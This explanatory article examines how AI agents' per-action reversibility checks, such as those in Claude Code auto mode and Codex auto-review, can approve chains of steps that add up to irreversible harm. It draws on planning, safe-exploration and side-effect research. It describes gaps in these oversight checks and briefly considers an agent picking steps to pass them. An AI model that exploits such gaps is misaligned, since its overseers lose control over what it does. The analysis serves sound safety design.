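# How AI actions that each look reversible can add up to irreversible harm

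## What a per-action reversibility check decides

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that carries out a task by acting on other software, such as by editing files, querying databases, sending messages or booking flights. Companies that deploy agents often let them take reversible actions on their own but make them ask a person before taking irreversible ones. This rule works well for single actions, but it can allow a series of actions whose combined result nobody can undo.

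The smallest case is a document that exists in only two copies. An agent proposes to delete the first copy. The permission system labels the deletion "restorable", under a rule that a lost copy can be restored from the other one, and allows it. When the agent proposes to delete the second copy, the system applies the same rule and allows that deletion too. The label is correct for the first deletion but wrong for the second, because no copy remains to restore the document from.

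### What agents may do without asking

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. An agent acts through tools, and a tool call is one use of a tool with particular arguments, such as "delete file" with the name of a file. The state is the condition of everything that tool calls can change. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent does in a task, with the states it passes through.

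A per-action check decides whether one proposed action is reversible, then lets it run or holds it accordingly. An action is reversible if it has a return path, a sequence of available actions that leads from the present state back to an earlier one. The point of no return is the first step after which no return path to an acceptable state exists, which in the example of the two copies is the second deletion.

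IMDA counts reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent's error can do, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions. In one of its case studies, the software firm Dayos scored every type of request to its IT help desk for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. About 60% of requests were low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles these without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

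Coding agents similarly have only some of their actions reviewed, depending largely on where an action takes place. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a bounded set of files and permissions, and a second agent reviews only requests to cross that boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer saw the other 720 and refused seven. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit most files in the project folder without review because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people can review those edits afterwards through version control, which stores successive versions of a project. A separate model, the classifier, judges most other actions.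 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier's targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Most of these actions are therefore presumed reversible because they happen inside the sandbox, and nobody checks whether a given edit can be undone. But a sandbox only limits how far an action reaches. It doesn't make the effects reversible, and it may well contain the only copy of a document.

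### Restoring and compensating

"Undo" can mean two different operations, and a check should distinguish them. Exact restoration brings back the earlier state. Compensation produces a different state that somebody accepts in its place. For example, when a shop refunds a payment, the customer has the money again, but both sides' accounts show two transactions instead of none. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a method based on compensation, called the saga, which splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

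Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, carry that idea over to agents. Their concern is a user who changes the request halfway through a task, and they want to know how much of the finished work can still adapt. They sort actions into four classes by the effect on the state of the world:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or fetching a web page.
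- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. In symbols, exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id: performing *a* and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. Setting a flag and unsetting it is an example.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. A traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee; a sender follows a mistaken email with a correction.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at prohibitive cost, such as deleting unique data without a backup.

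Zhai and colleagues derive from these definitions that repairing a conflicting compensable action always uses some resources, and that a conflicting irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the user's new request in full. Better planning cannot change either result, because both follow from what the available tools do.

"Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper's formula, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), expresses only that. Deleting a file satisfies the formula but changes the world, so the paper's verbal condition has to define the class. The scheme also treats creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. These examples differ in the state in which the agent deletes. Yet the scheme classifies the agent's available actions before the task begins, when nobody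 knows in which state the agent will use them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility levels, each with a suggested policy. An action takes the level of its worst effect, and an action the system does not recognise counts as R4.

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes within the declared boundary | Act alone |
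| R1, restorable | The earlier state comes back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: disclosure, destruction without recovery | Never act alone |

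The two classifications mostly match, with R3 as an extra level between compensable and irreversible, but they differ on the sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because a correction can follow. Waghmare and Sufi rate content that the agent meant to deliver to outsiders as R4, even if someone can later delete the stored message, since the recipients may already know what it said. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, whereas changes to credentials are R3 in the table above. A second reset restores the user's access but not the old password, so by the stricter vocabulary it is compensation.

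### Undo for whom, until when, and of what

Disagreements of this kind usually arise because the word "reversible" leaves something out. Waghmare and Sufi spell out what is missing as three conditions for exact restoration. First, there must be a full record of the prior state, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition but neither of the others. It may record exactly what a customer's entry used to contain but give the agent no way to restore it.

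The principal in the second condition is the person or system whose powers determine whether something counts as undoable. If an agent drops a table, an administrator with access to last night's backup may be able to restore it. The loss is then R1 for the administrator but R3 for the agent, which has to find the administrator first. A check that tacitly judges reversibility by the administrator's powers will pass actions that the agent could never repair by itself.

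Verdicts also go out of date. Many systems keep a deleted file for some days before purging it. If they keep it for thirty days, a deletion that was reversible when the agent made it is irreversible on the thirty-first day after, even if nobody has done anything in between. Other people's work can also make an action harder to undo. Restoring a saved copy of a file a week later still brings back the old text, but it may erase what a colleague has added since.

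Finally, a check has to specify what counts as part of the state, because a restoration is *exact* only with respect to those things. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a software release, where reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract the version already released. A description of an undo should therefore name the consequences it reverses, not just the command. Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own draft labels shows how much depends on what counts as part of the state. Of the reviewer's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The reviewer was one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figures do not measure the labels' accuracy. The stated sources of disagreement are more useful, and include whether outside observation counts, who can carry out the recovery, and whether the rating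 should allow for a possible failure.

### Labels and computed verdicts

A permission system can decide whether an action is reversible either by reading a label that somebody attached to the tool in advance or by working it out from the state when the agent proposes the action.

Labels are common because they are easy to add. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. Client software may then skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. In a review of these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that they are hints, which clients should distrust unless they trust the supplier, and that one tool's label cannot show a risk that depends on which other tools are in use. None of the labels specifies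 how to undo an action or how long undoing it remains possible. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five levels, the result differed from their own draft labels for 118 of 481 tools, about a quarter. Both sets of labels are judgements about tools in general, so the comparison shows how much the two vocabularies differ, but not which is right. Even a carefully chosen label can fail because it leaves out context. Waghmare and Sufi rate closing a browser tab as R3, but in their trials whether unsaved text came back depended on the browser and the kind of text box.

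A definition from automated planning shows what the label "reversible" leaves out. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) describes a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and defines reversibility relative to a set of states *S*. An action *a* is uniformly *S*-reversible if there is a single sequence of actions π such that, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* is possible, performing *a* and then π leads back to *s*. The set may contain all conceivable states, only those reachable from the start of the task, or only those that meet some stated condition.

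Let A and B stand for the facts that the first and second copies exist. Deleting the first copy in the state {A, B} leaves {B}, and duplicating the remaining copy restores {A, B}. Deleting it in the state {A} leaves the empty set, with nothing to copy. "Delete the first copy" is thus reversible if *S* contains only {A, B}, but not if *S* includes {A}, which the agent can reach by deleting the second copy first. A label that holds for the whole task would have to be "not reversible", because the label "restorable" depends on an unstated assumption about *S*.

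A check can compute whether an action is reversible instead of assuming it from a label, but the computation is hard. Faber and colleagues note that, even for undo sequences of moderate length, deciding whether an action is reversible in all states is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical systems therefore search a small model that a person has prepared. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person write down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool reverses or compensates for it and under what condition. At every turn, the program rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made, looks for an undo sequence whose conditions hold in that state, and scores the sequence by its weakest step. An irreversible step scores zero, and the program refuses any call that scores below 0.80. For example, if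 the person had made the existence of another copy a condition for restoring a deleted file, the program would allow the deletion of the first of two copies but refuse the deletion of the second. Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof that recovery will work. Like a label, the check can't account for a condition that the person forgot to include.

Products mix the two methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, one of Claude Code's modes generally runs commands to delete or move files inside the working folder without asking the user, a decision based on the type of command and where it acts. In auto mode, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the program checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The Model Context Protocol's tool group has a similar step on its agenda, the question of whether some labels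 should be evaluated while the agent runs instead of being fixed beforehand.

### A fault in the check or in the chain

The document with two copies was lost because the check was wrong about the second deletion. A correct verdict, given the state at that moment, would have stopped that deletion. Correct verdicts would also prevent losses that occur because a check assumes the wrong principal or defines the state too narrowly.

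Other losses can occur even when the check judges every action correctly. For example, an agent might book and cancel a ticket forty times, paying a $25 fee each time. The check correctly classes each cancellation as compensable at a bounded and knowable cost, but the principal loses $1,000. The advance budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2 would catch this, but only because it adds up costs across actions. Exactly reversible steps seem safer, because undoing them in reverse order restores the starting state, but that proof depends on conditions that working systems often don't meet. When permitted steps lead to an irreversible outcome, the question is therefore whether a correct verdict on each action, in the state where the agent took it, would have prevented the loss. If so, the remedy is a better check. If not, the harm comes from the sequence of actions, and improving a test of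 single actions won't prevent it.

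## When a chain of reversible steps can be undone, and when it cannot

Checking that each action is reversible provably prevents irreversible outcomes, however many steps the agent takes, if the check is always right and nothing changes except through the agent's own actions.

### Why return paths join

Suppose an agent starts in state *s*₀ and its actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ lead through the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The check allows an action *a*ᵢ only if there is a return path *r*ᵢ that is certain to lead from *s*ᵢ back to exactly *s*ᵢ₋₁. Then following *r*ₙ, *r*ₙ₋₁, …, *r*₁ in that order leads from *s*ₙ back to *s*₀.

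The proof is by induction. After no actions, the agent is still in *s*₀. Now assume the claim holds after *n* actions and the agent takes one more. The agent can follow *r*ₙ₊₁ from *s*ₙ₊₁ back to *s*ₙ, and by assumption it can then return from *s*ₙ to *s*₀.

This works because *r*ₙ₊₁ restores *s*ₙ in every respect, including the agent's permissions and the backups it can reach, so the older return paths work as they did when they passed the check. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Even an agent that picks its steps to pass the check can't combine them into something irreversible, because at least one step would have to lack a return path, and that step would fail the check.

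The order of the undo steps matters. Suppose an agent creates a folder, moves a report into it and renames the report. To undo this, the agent restores the name, moves the report out and deletes the folder. Zhai and colleagues' recovery procedure, as printed, instead runs from the earliest conflicting action to the latest. That order works for actions that don't depend on one another, but following it here would mean trying to delete the folder while the report was still inside.

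*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011), a paper on automated planning, contains a version of the proof in which each action has a single inverse that adds the facts the action deleted and deletes the facts it added. The inverse restores the earlier state if the original action deletes only facts that it required to be true and adds only facts that were false. Setting and unsetting a flag, which Zhai and colleagues give as a reversible pair, can violate the second condition. If the flag was already on, setting it changes nothing, and unsetting it afterwards turns it off. Setting the flag leaves it on whether it started on or off, so the result doesn't show which state to restore. Lanese, Phillips and Ulidowski (2023), who study the theory of reversible computing, report wide agreement that a sequential computation is reversible only if different inputs always produce different outputs.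 An agent can meet that requirement by recording the flag's old value before setting it.

An irreversible outcome therefore also has a first irreversible step. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn by trial and error and sometimes get stuck until a person resets them, for instance after knocking an object off a table. Xie and colleagues observe that every trajectory consists of a reversible segment followed by an irreversible one, which may be empty. If the robot can get back to the start from one state, it can also get back from any earlier state on the trajectory, by first continuing to the later one. A binary search can therefore find the first irreversible state by asking a person about ten questions for a trajectory of 1,000 steps. In a simulated maze, Xie and colleagues needed about 3,260 such answers to label 200,000 states.

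But their definition of "reversible" is weaker than the one in the proof. It requires only a non-zero chance of getting back, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as reversible. If the definition required certainty, the division into two segments could fail wherever chance plays a part. For example, a robot might be in a state from which its only way home works half the time, try it, and succeed. It would then have moved from a state where return was uncertain to one where return is certain. So the first step that makes return uncertain need not be the point of no return.

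### When the check leaves out part of the state

In the case of the document with two copies, the second deletion has no return path. The first deletion has one, *r*₁, which leads from the state {B}, in which only the second copy exists, back to {A, B}. The label "restorable" implies that the second deletion can be undone by an action *r*₂, "duplicate the first copy", but the first copy is already gone. The path *r*₁ is still valid, but the agent can no longer reach {B}, where it begins.

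The chain proof requires only that each action have some return path from the state it actually produced, and that path can differ each time. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this plain reversibility from uniform reversibility, in which a single sequence of actions, the reverse plan, must work every time. A label such as "undo by copying the file back" implies uniform reversibility.

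*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) restates a test for cases where the reverse plan must work in every conceivable state. The action and every step of its reverse plan may require, add or delete only facts that are among the action's preconditions. An ordinary delete command fails this test because its only precondition is that the file exists, while its reverse plan also needs a second copy. The command "delete this copy if the other one exists" passes. Its preconditions are that copies A and B both exist, and its reverse plan, copying B back to A, involves no other facts. The label "restorable" would be correct for this command in every state, and once A was deleted, the command could not delete B. A tool designer can therefore sometimes make a label correct by building the missing condition into the tool.

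A later step can also remove something that an earlier undo needs. Suppose an agent moves a folder into a restricted archive. It can undo the move as long as it has permission to write there. It then gives up that permission because the task no longer seems to require it. A check that covers only files would pass this second step, since no files change, and the agent could no longer get the folder out. An exact check would treat permissions as part of the state and reject the second step, because the agent can't restore the permission itself. If it could, the proof would apply, and the agent would undo both steps by first taking back the permission and then moving the folder.

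Designs that judge one object at a time can miss dependencies between objects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a runtime, the program that carries out an agent's calls, which treats an effect as reversible if it can restore a single object to its prior state from a recent snapshot, without outside coordination. If the snapshot of a customer table is an hour older than the snapshot of the orders, restoring both can produce a combination that never existed, with an order from a customer who isn't in the table. Checks that compute whether an action can be undone can also leave things out. The version of the program that Kang and colleagues tested did not simulate the complete state after the proposed action, and any return path has to start from that state.

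A more accurate verdict on one particular action would have prevented each of these losses.

### Small losses that pass at every step

The proof also requires that every return path be certain to work and restore the state exactly. Few practical checks can require this, so most require only that a return be very likely to work, take little effort, or restore the state closely enough. Every step can meet such a standard while the whole chain falls far short of it.

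If an agent has a 0.99 chance of undoing each of 100 steps, and the chances are independent, its chance of undoing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance falls to about one half after 69 steps. To keep a 0.99 chance over all 100 steps, the agent needs a chance of about 0.9999 at each. The result is different if the chances are not independent. If all the undo operations use the same backup server and fail only when that server fails, the chance of undoing the whole chain stays at 0.99. If no two failures can happen together, the chance is zero, because the 100 failure probabilities of 0.01 add up to 1.

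The score that Kang and colleagues use also doesn't account for how risk accumulates across steps. It rates a sequence by its weakest step, so a sequence of three steps that each score 0.80 also scores 0.80. The scores aren't probabilities, but if they were, and the steps were independent, the sequence would work only about half the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a list of safe states and actions can't ensure that a robot exploring an unfamiliar environment will be able to get home. In one of their examples, two plans begin with the same action in the same state. One plan keeps a 0.8 chance of getting home, whereas the other repeats a single action and is certain to end in a state with no exit. The shared first action is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because safety depends on how often the robot visits each state as well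 as which states it visits. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require of the plan as a whole that, if someone recalls the robot, its chance of getting home is at least δ, a threshold the user chooses.

Repair times also add up. A check that allows any action whose effects take at most five minutes to repair can let through 200 actions that together take 1,000 minutes to repair, or almost 17 hours. This total is an upper limit, because there may be a faster way to repair the effects than undoing each action in turn. For example, restoring a snapshot taken before the task began might take five minutes however many actions followed. But the per-action check doesn't establish that such a shortcut exists.

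Even for a single action, a low-cost way to undo it may be possible but not guaranteed. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies actions that can have more than one outcome, using the example of a shopping agent. Every action costs one unit, except returning an item, which costs ten. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of one unit, either by removing the item or, if it has sold out in the meantime, by searching again.

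Placing the order is harder to undo. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart, which takes three units in total. After it ships, the same recovery takes at least 12 units. No fixed number is sure to be enough, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back, and the agent then has to search again. The agent will still eventually succeed if every attempt has some chance of success.

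Canonaco and colleagues distinguish between a possible return to the earlier state, a guaranteed return with no limit on its cost, and a guaranteed return at limited cost. They suggest that an agent consult a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable guaranteed limit. Out of 1,871 actions in standard planning problems, they certified a guaranteed limit for 383 and proved 158 irreversible, while their tests could not classify 813. For another 506, all but two of them from a single problem domain, the recovery plans they found guarantee an eventual return but have no limit on the cost. They also prove that some combined recovery plans cost only as much as their most expensive part, rather than the sum of the parts. That result covers recovery from one action taken in different states, so it does not apply to recovery from 200 actions in a row.

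Inexact restoration adds up in a similar way. Suppose a check accepts any step after which the agent can recover 99% of what was there before, such as saving a photograph in a format that discards a little detail. If each of 50 steps loses 1% of what the previous step left, the principal keeps only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, of the original. Inexact restoration may also prevent the agent from undoing earlier steps. The check approved *r*₄₉ as a path from the exact state *s*₄₉, and it may not work from a state that is 99% the same, for example if the missing 1% includes the key to an encrypted backup.

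A tolerance of 1% also requires a way to measure how far apart two states are. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that any such measure depends on what people value. In his thought experiment, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The salts in the bucket differ slightly from those in the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath somebody's late husband took, the robot can't undo the damage at all.

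The physical event is the same in all three cases, so describing it isn't enough to determine whether the robot can reverse it. The robot also can't just avoid the bucket to be safe, because almost every action is irreversible in some respect that somebody could care about, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that any usable test of reversibility has to include some information about human preferences, though not all of them. Designers of penalties for side effects have looked for ways to need less of this information.

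Judging single actions more accurately is therefore not enough when a check allows some tolerance. The check can estimate every probability and loss correctly and still allow the whole sequence, because it applies its limit to each step separately.

### Changes that the agent does not make

The proof assumes that nothing happens between one action and the next, but in a real system, time passes and other people and programs act.

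A chain of actions can become impossible to undo fully even if every action is still within its undo window when the undoing starts. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions over eight hours, and each takes five minutes to undo. If the agent then immediately starts undoing them in reverse order, it reaches the first action after 199 × 5 = 995 minutes, or 16 hours and 35 minutes, when that action is 24 hours and 35 minutes old. If the first action deleted a file and the system purges deleted files after 24 hours, the agent is too late to restore it. Reverse order makes this worse because the oldest action, whose window closes first, is undone last.

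The agent could sometimes undo the oldest action first. According to Lanese and colleagues, when several processes run at once, a process can undo an action exactly when that action is independent of all the actions that followed it. The agent could therefore undo the deletion of an unrelated file right away, but before it could undo creating the folder that now holds the report, it would have to undo the later actions that depend on that folder.

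The same condition explains why other people's work is an obstacle. If an agent renames a column in a database and a colleague then writes a report that uses the new name, undoing the change breaks the report unless the colleague updates it too, so the return path now includes an action that only the colleague can take. In controlled trials with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi likewise found that recovery depended on later changes as well as on what somebody had saved beforehand. Two agents can even lose the document with two copies while both follow a correct rule, if each confirms that the other copy exists before either deletes its own.

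Other changes are permanent. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of planning problems, includes a version of a route-planning problem in which every move records that the traveller has visited a place. The traveller can go back, but the record of the visit remains. Disclosure works the same way. An agent that publishes a page by mistake can fully undo the mistake by taking the page down, but only if nobody has read it yet. The agent can therefore lose the ability to undo its mistake without taking any further action.

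Whether a better check on each action would prevent these losses depends on the period the check covers. An agent that publishes a page may be able to undo this now, but it cannot be sure of undoing it tomorrow regardless of what readers do, so a check that required that assurance would have blocked publication. This stricter standard would also block much ordinary work, since colleagues may build on almost any shared file. A practical check would instead need to estimate how soon others are likely to read or use a change and how long the principal will take to notice a mistake.

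### Harmless states from which harm is unavoidable

The principal may care more about whether a later harm can still be avoided than about whether the agent can return to an earlier state. A harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the only remaining copy of a document is on a temporary disk that the system empties at midnight, and neither the agent nor its principal has permission to copy files off that disk. At noon the document still exists, but its loss is already certain.

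The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to deal with such situations. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids failure for all time. In the notation of Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*,

𝒳_V = { x : there is a controller u such that, for all times t, φ(x, u, t) ∉ 𝒳_F },

where 𝒳_F is the set of failure states, a controller is a rule for choosing actions, and φ(x, u, t) is the state at time *t* after starting in *x* and following *u*. Once a system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time, whatever anyone does. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake that farming affects. In some states the lake is still within acceptable limits, but even the most severe controls can no longer keep it there. It will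 become eutrophic, meaning overloaded with nutrients, or the farming will become unsustainable.

A check that refuses only actions that cause harm at once will therefore let a system leave the kernel. Massiani and colleagues point out that requiring a controller to avoid failure at each step isn't enough, because it may reach a state where every available step fails. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a paper on the robustness of moving systems, describes how to calculate the kernel when there are finitely many states. The calculation starts with all pairs of a state and an action that don't fail immediately. It then removes every pair that leads to a state with no remaining action, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the temporary disk example, it would first remove the state just before midnight, then the one before that, and so on back to the moment when the agent deleted the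 permanent copy.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to intensive care. It defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome will occur with probability one, whatever treatment follows, and a rescue state as one from which a good outcome is reachable with probability one. The paper uses a small simulated maze to show why dead ends are hard to notice. After entering one, a player may keep moving for a random number of steps before reaching a "death gate", though no move can help.

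They then trained neural networks on the records of patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced the chance of survival, in some cases a day before death. The estimates come from past records, and nobody can observe what a different treatment would have done for the same patient.

Fatemi and colleagues also propose that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the decision-maker should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, they should choose a treatment with an 80% risk no more than 20% of the time. This rule works well for large risks, but it allows a treatment with a 1% risk 99% of the time. Over 100 such decisions with independent risks, the chance of avoiding a dead end is again only about 0.37.

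In a closed world, exact reversibility keeps an agent out of dead ends. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* proves this for planning problems: if the agent can return to the start from every state, and can reach its goal from the start, it can reach the goal from any state by going back first. Schwartz, Boockmann and Martin (2025), in *On domain generators for the evaluation of action reversibility in STRIPS*, mention that plans made up only of reversible actions can cope with a change of goal halfway through.

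However, the way back must itself be harmless. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests this with a simulated rover on Martian terrain. When the rover considered safety but not its ability to return, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When it considered only its ability to return, it treated every place as reachable and attempted an unsafe move. The method that considered both explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

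Conversely, an irreversible action does not always make harm more likely. In one standard planning problem, an agent can inflate a tyre but cannot deflate it. Nothing else in the problem requires a flat tyre, so the agent loses nothing it could need. A check that requires exact reversal would block this action, but a check for dead ends would allow it.

### What a corrected check has to know

These results suggest a stricter test, which would allow a proposed action only if one known plan leads to an acceptable state from every state that could result, without causing harm on the way. The principal must be able to carry out the plan within fixed limits on time, cost and the probability of failure, allowing for what other people are likely to do. These limits should cover the whole way back to an acceptable state, not just the way back to the previous step.

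The last requirement deals with small losses. If the agent has an independent 0.99 chance of undoing each step and the check requires at least a 0.90 chance of undoing them all, the check allows ten steps and blocks the eleventh, unless a better way back exists. If each repair takes five minutes and total repair time is limited to one hour, it allows twelve steps and blocks the thirteenth. The designer still has to choose which states are acceptable, which includes choosing a baseline.

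The agent must know the plan for getting back, because a return path can exist and still be useless. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a robot that knows one of two routes leads home, but each is equally likely and it can't tell which before choosing. An agent with two backups would be in the same position if one were corrupt, it couldn't tell which, and restoring either would overwrite the other. A way back exists whichever route or backup is the good one, but no single plan works in both cases.

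A checker therefore needs far more information than a label contains. It needs the current state, including permissions, snapshots and when each undo window closes. It needs a model of what the action may cause and what other people may do next, and some knowledge of which differences the principal cares about. It must also keep track of the state the agent should be able to return to.

Even with all this information, the calculation is hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan has the required chance of return. *The FF Planning System* (2011) proves that deciding whether a planning problem has no dead ends is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Morak and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a whole type of action is reversible, if the conditions on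 the state can be arbitrary and the set of objects is not fixed.

Practical checkers have to approximate, and the direction of their errors matters. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual numerical methods for computing a viability kernel divide the possible states into a finite grid, and so may classify unsafe states as safe. Its own method errs on the side of caution at any grid size. Moldovan and Abbeel also err on the side of caution, replacing their condition with a stricter one that a computer can test efficiently. Their robot keeps the required chance of getting home, provided its beliefs about the terrain are sound, but it may avoid some places from which it could have returned.

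## Measuring loss from the last step or from the start

Limiting a whole trajectory requires measuring how much an agent has lost along the way. One measure comes from research on side effects, which are changes the task did not need, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so researchers have tried penalising an agent for closing off states it could otherwise have reached.

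### What an agent has closed off

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates two choices in designing a side-effect penalty. One is the baseline, which is the state the penalty compares with the present state. The other is the measure of how far the present state falls short of the baseline.

Their measures rest on the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

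R(x; y) = max_π E[ γᵣ^N ],

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *N* is the number of steps that π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state 100 steps away about 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach 0. If γᵣ is 1, distance makes no difference, and R is the agent's best chance of ever getting to *y*.

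The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), where sₜ is the present state and s′ₜ the baseline. It expresses how hard it is to get back to the baseline, but not how much the agent has destroyed. The score is already at its maximum of 1 after one broken vase, so it cannot rise after a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 ).

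For each state *s*, this measure calculates how much less reachable *s* is from the present state than from the baseline, counts any increase as zero, and averages the results over all |S| states. If γᵣ is 1 and nothing depends on chance, the result is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but cannot reach now.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the state in which the task began.
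- *Inaction throughout*: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- *Inaction at the last step*: the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

They tested the combinations in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability led the agent to remove the sushi, because every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable once the diner has eaten it. Neither inaction baseline had this effect, because the diner also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

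In another world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. When the baseline was inaction from the start and γᵣ was 0.99, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. When γᵣ was 1, the agent did not put the vase back, because taking it off the belt is reversible and so has no penalty.

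In the third world, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back but ends up on the wrong side of it. Neither route allows an exact return, so unreachability scored both 1 and failed with every baseline. A per-action check that requires exact restoration would also refuse both pushes. Relative reachability favoured the longer route because it closes off fewer states.

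| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Unreachability | Inaction throughout | Passed | Failed if discounted | Failed |
| Unreachability | Inaction at the last step | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability | Inaction throughout | Passed | Failed if discounted | Passed |
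| Relative reachability | Inaction at the last step | Passed | Passed | Passed |

These are small gridworld results from 2018 and 2019. Krakovna and colleagues built each world to bring out one fault and tuned the weight of each penalty for each world. The results show that a fault can occur, but not how often it would occur elsewhere.

### Why a running sum catches slow loss

Measuring loss against inaction at the last step worked best in these tests, but it covers only one step at a time. Whether it can reveal a slow loss depends on how a system uses the scores.

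Suppose nothing changes except through the agent's actions. Doing nothing then leaves the state as it was, so the baseline for step *t* is simply sₜ₋₁. Write ℓₜ = d(sₜ; sₜ₋₁) for the loss at that step and L = d(sₙ; s₀) for the total loss after *n* steps. Then

L ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

This is because the drop in any state's reachability over the whole trajectory equals the sum of the drops at each step, with increases counted as negative drops. Relative reachability replaces any increase with zero, which can only make the sum larger. Averaging over all states gives the inequality. If γᵣ is 1 and nothing depends on chance, the two sides are equal, because any state the agent can reach after a step was already reachable before it, so reachability never increases.

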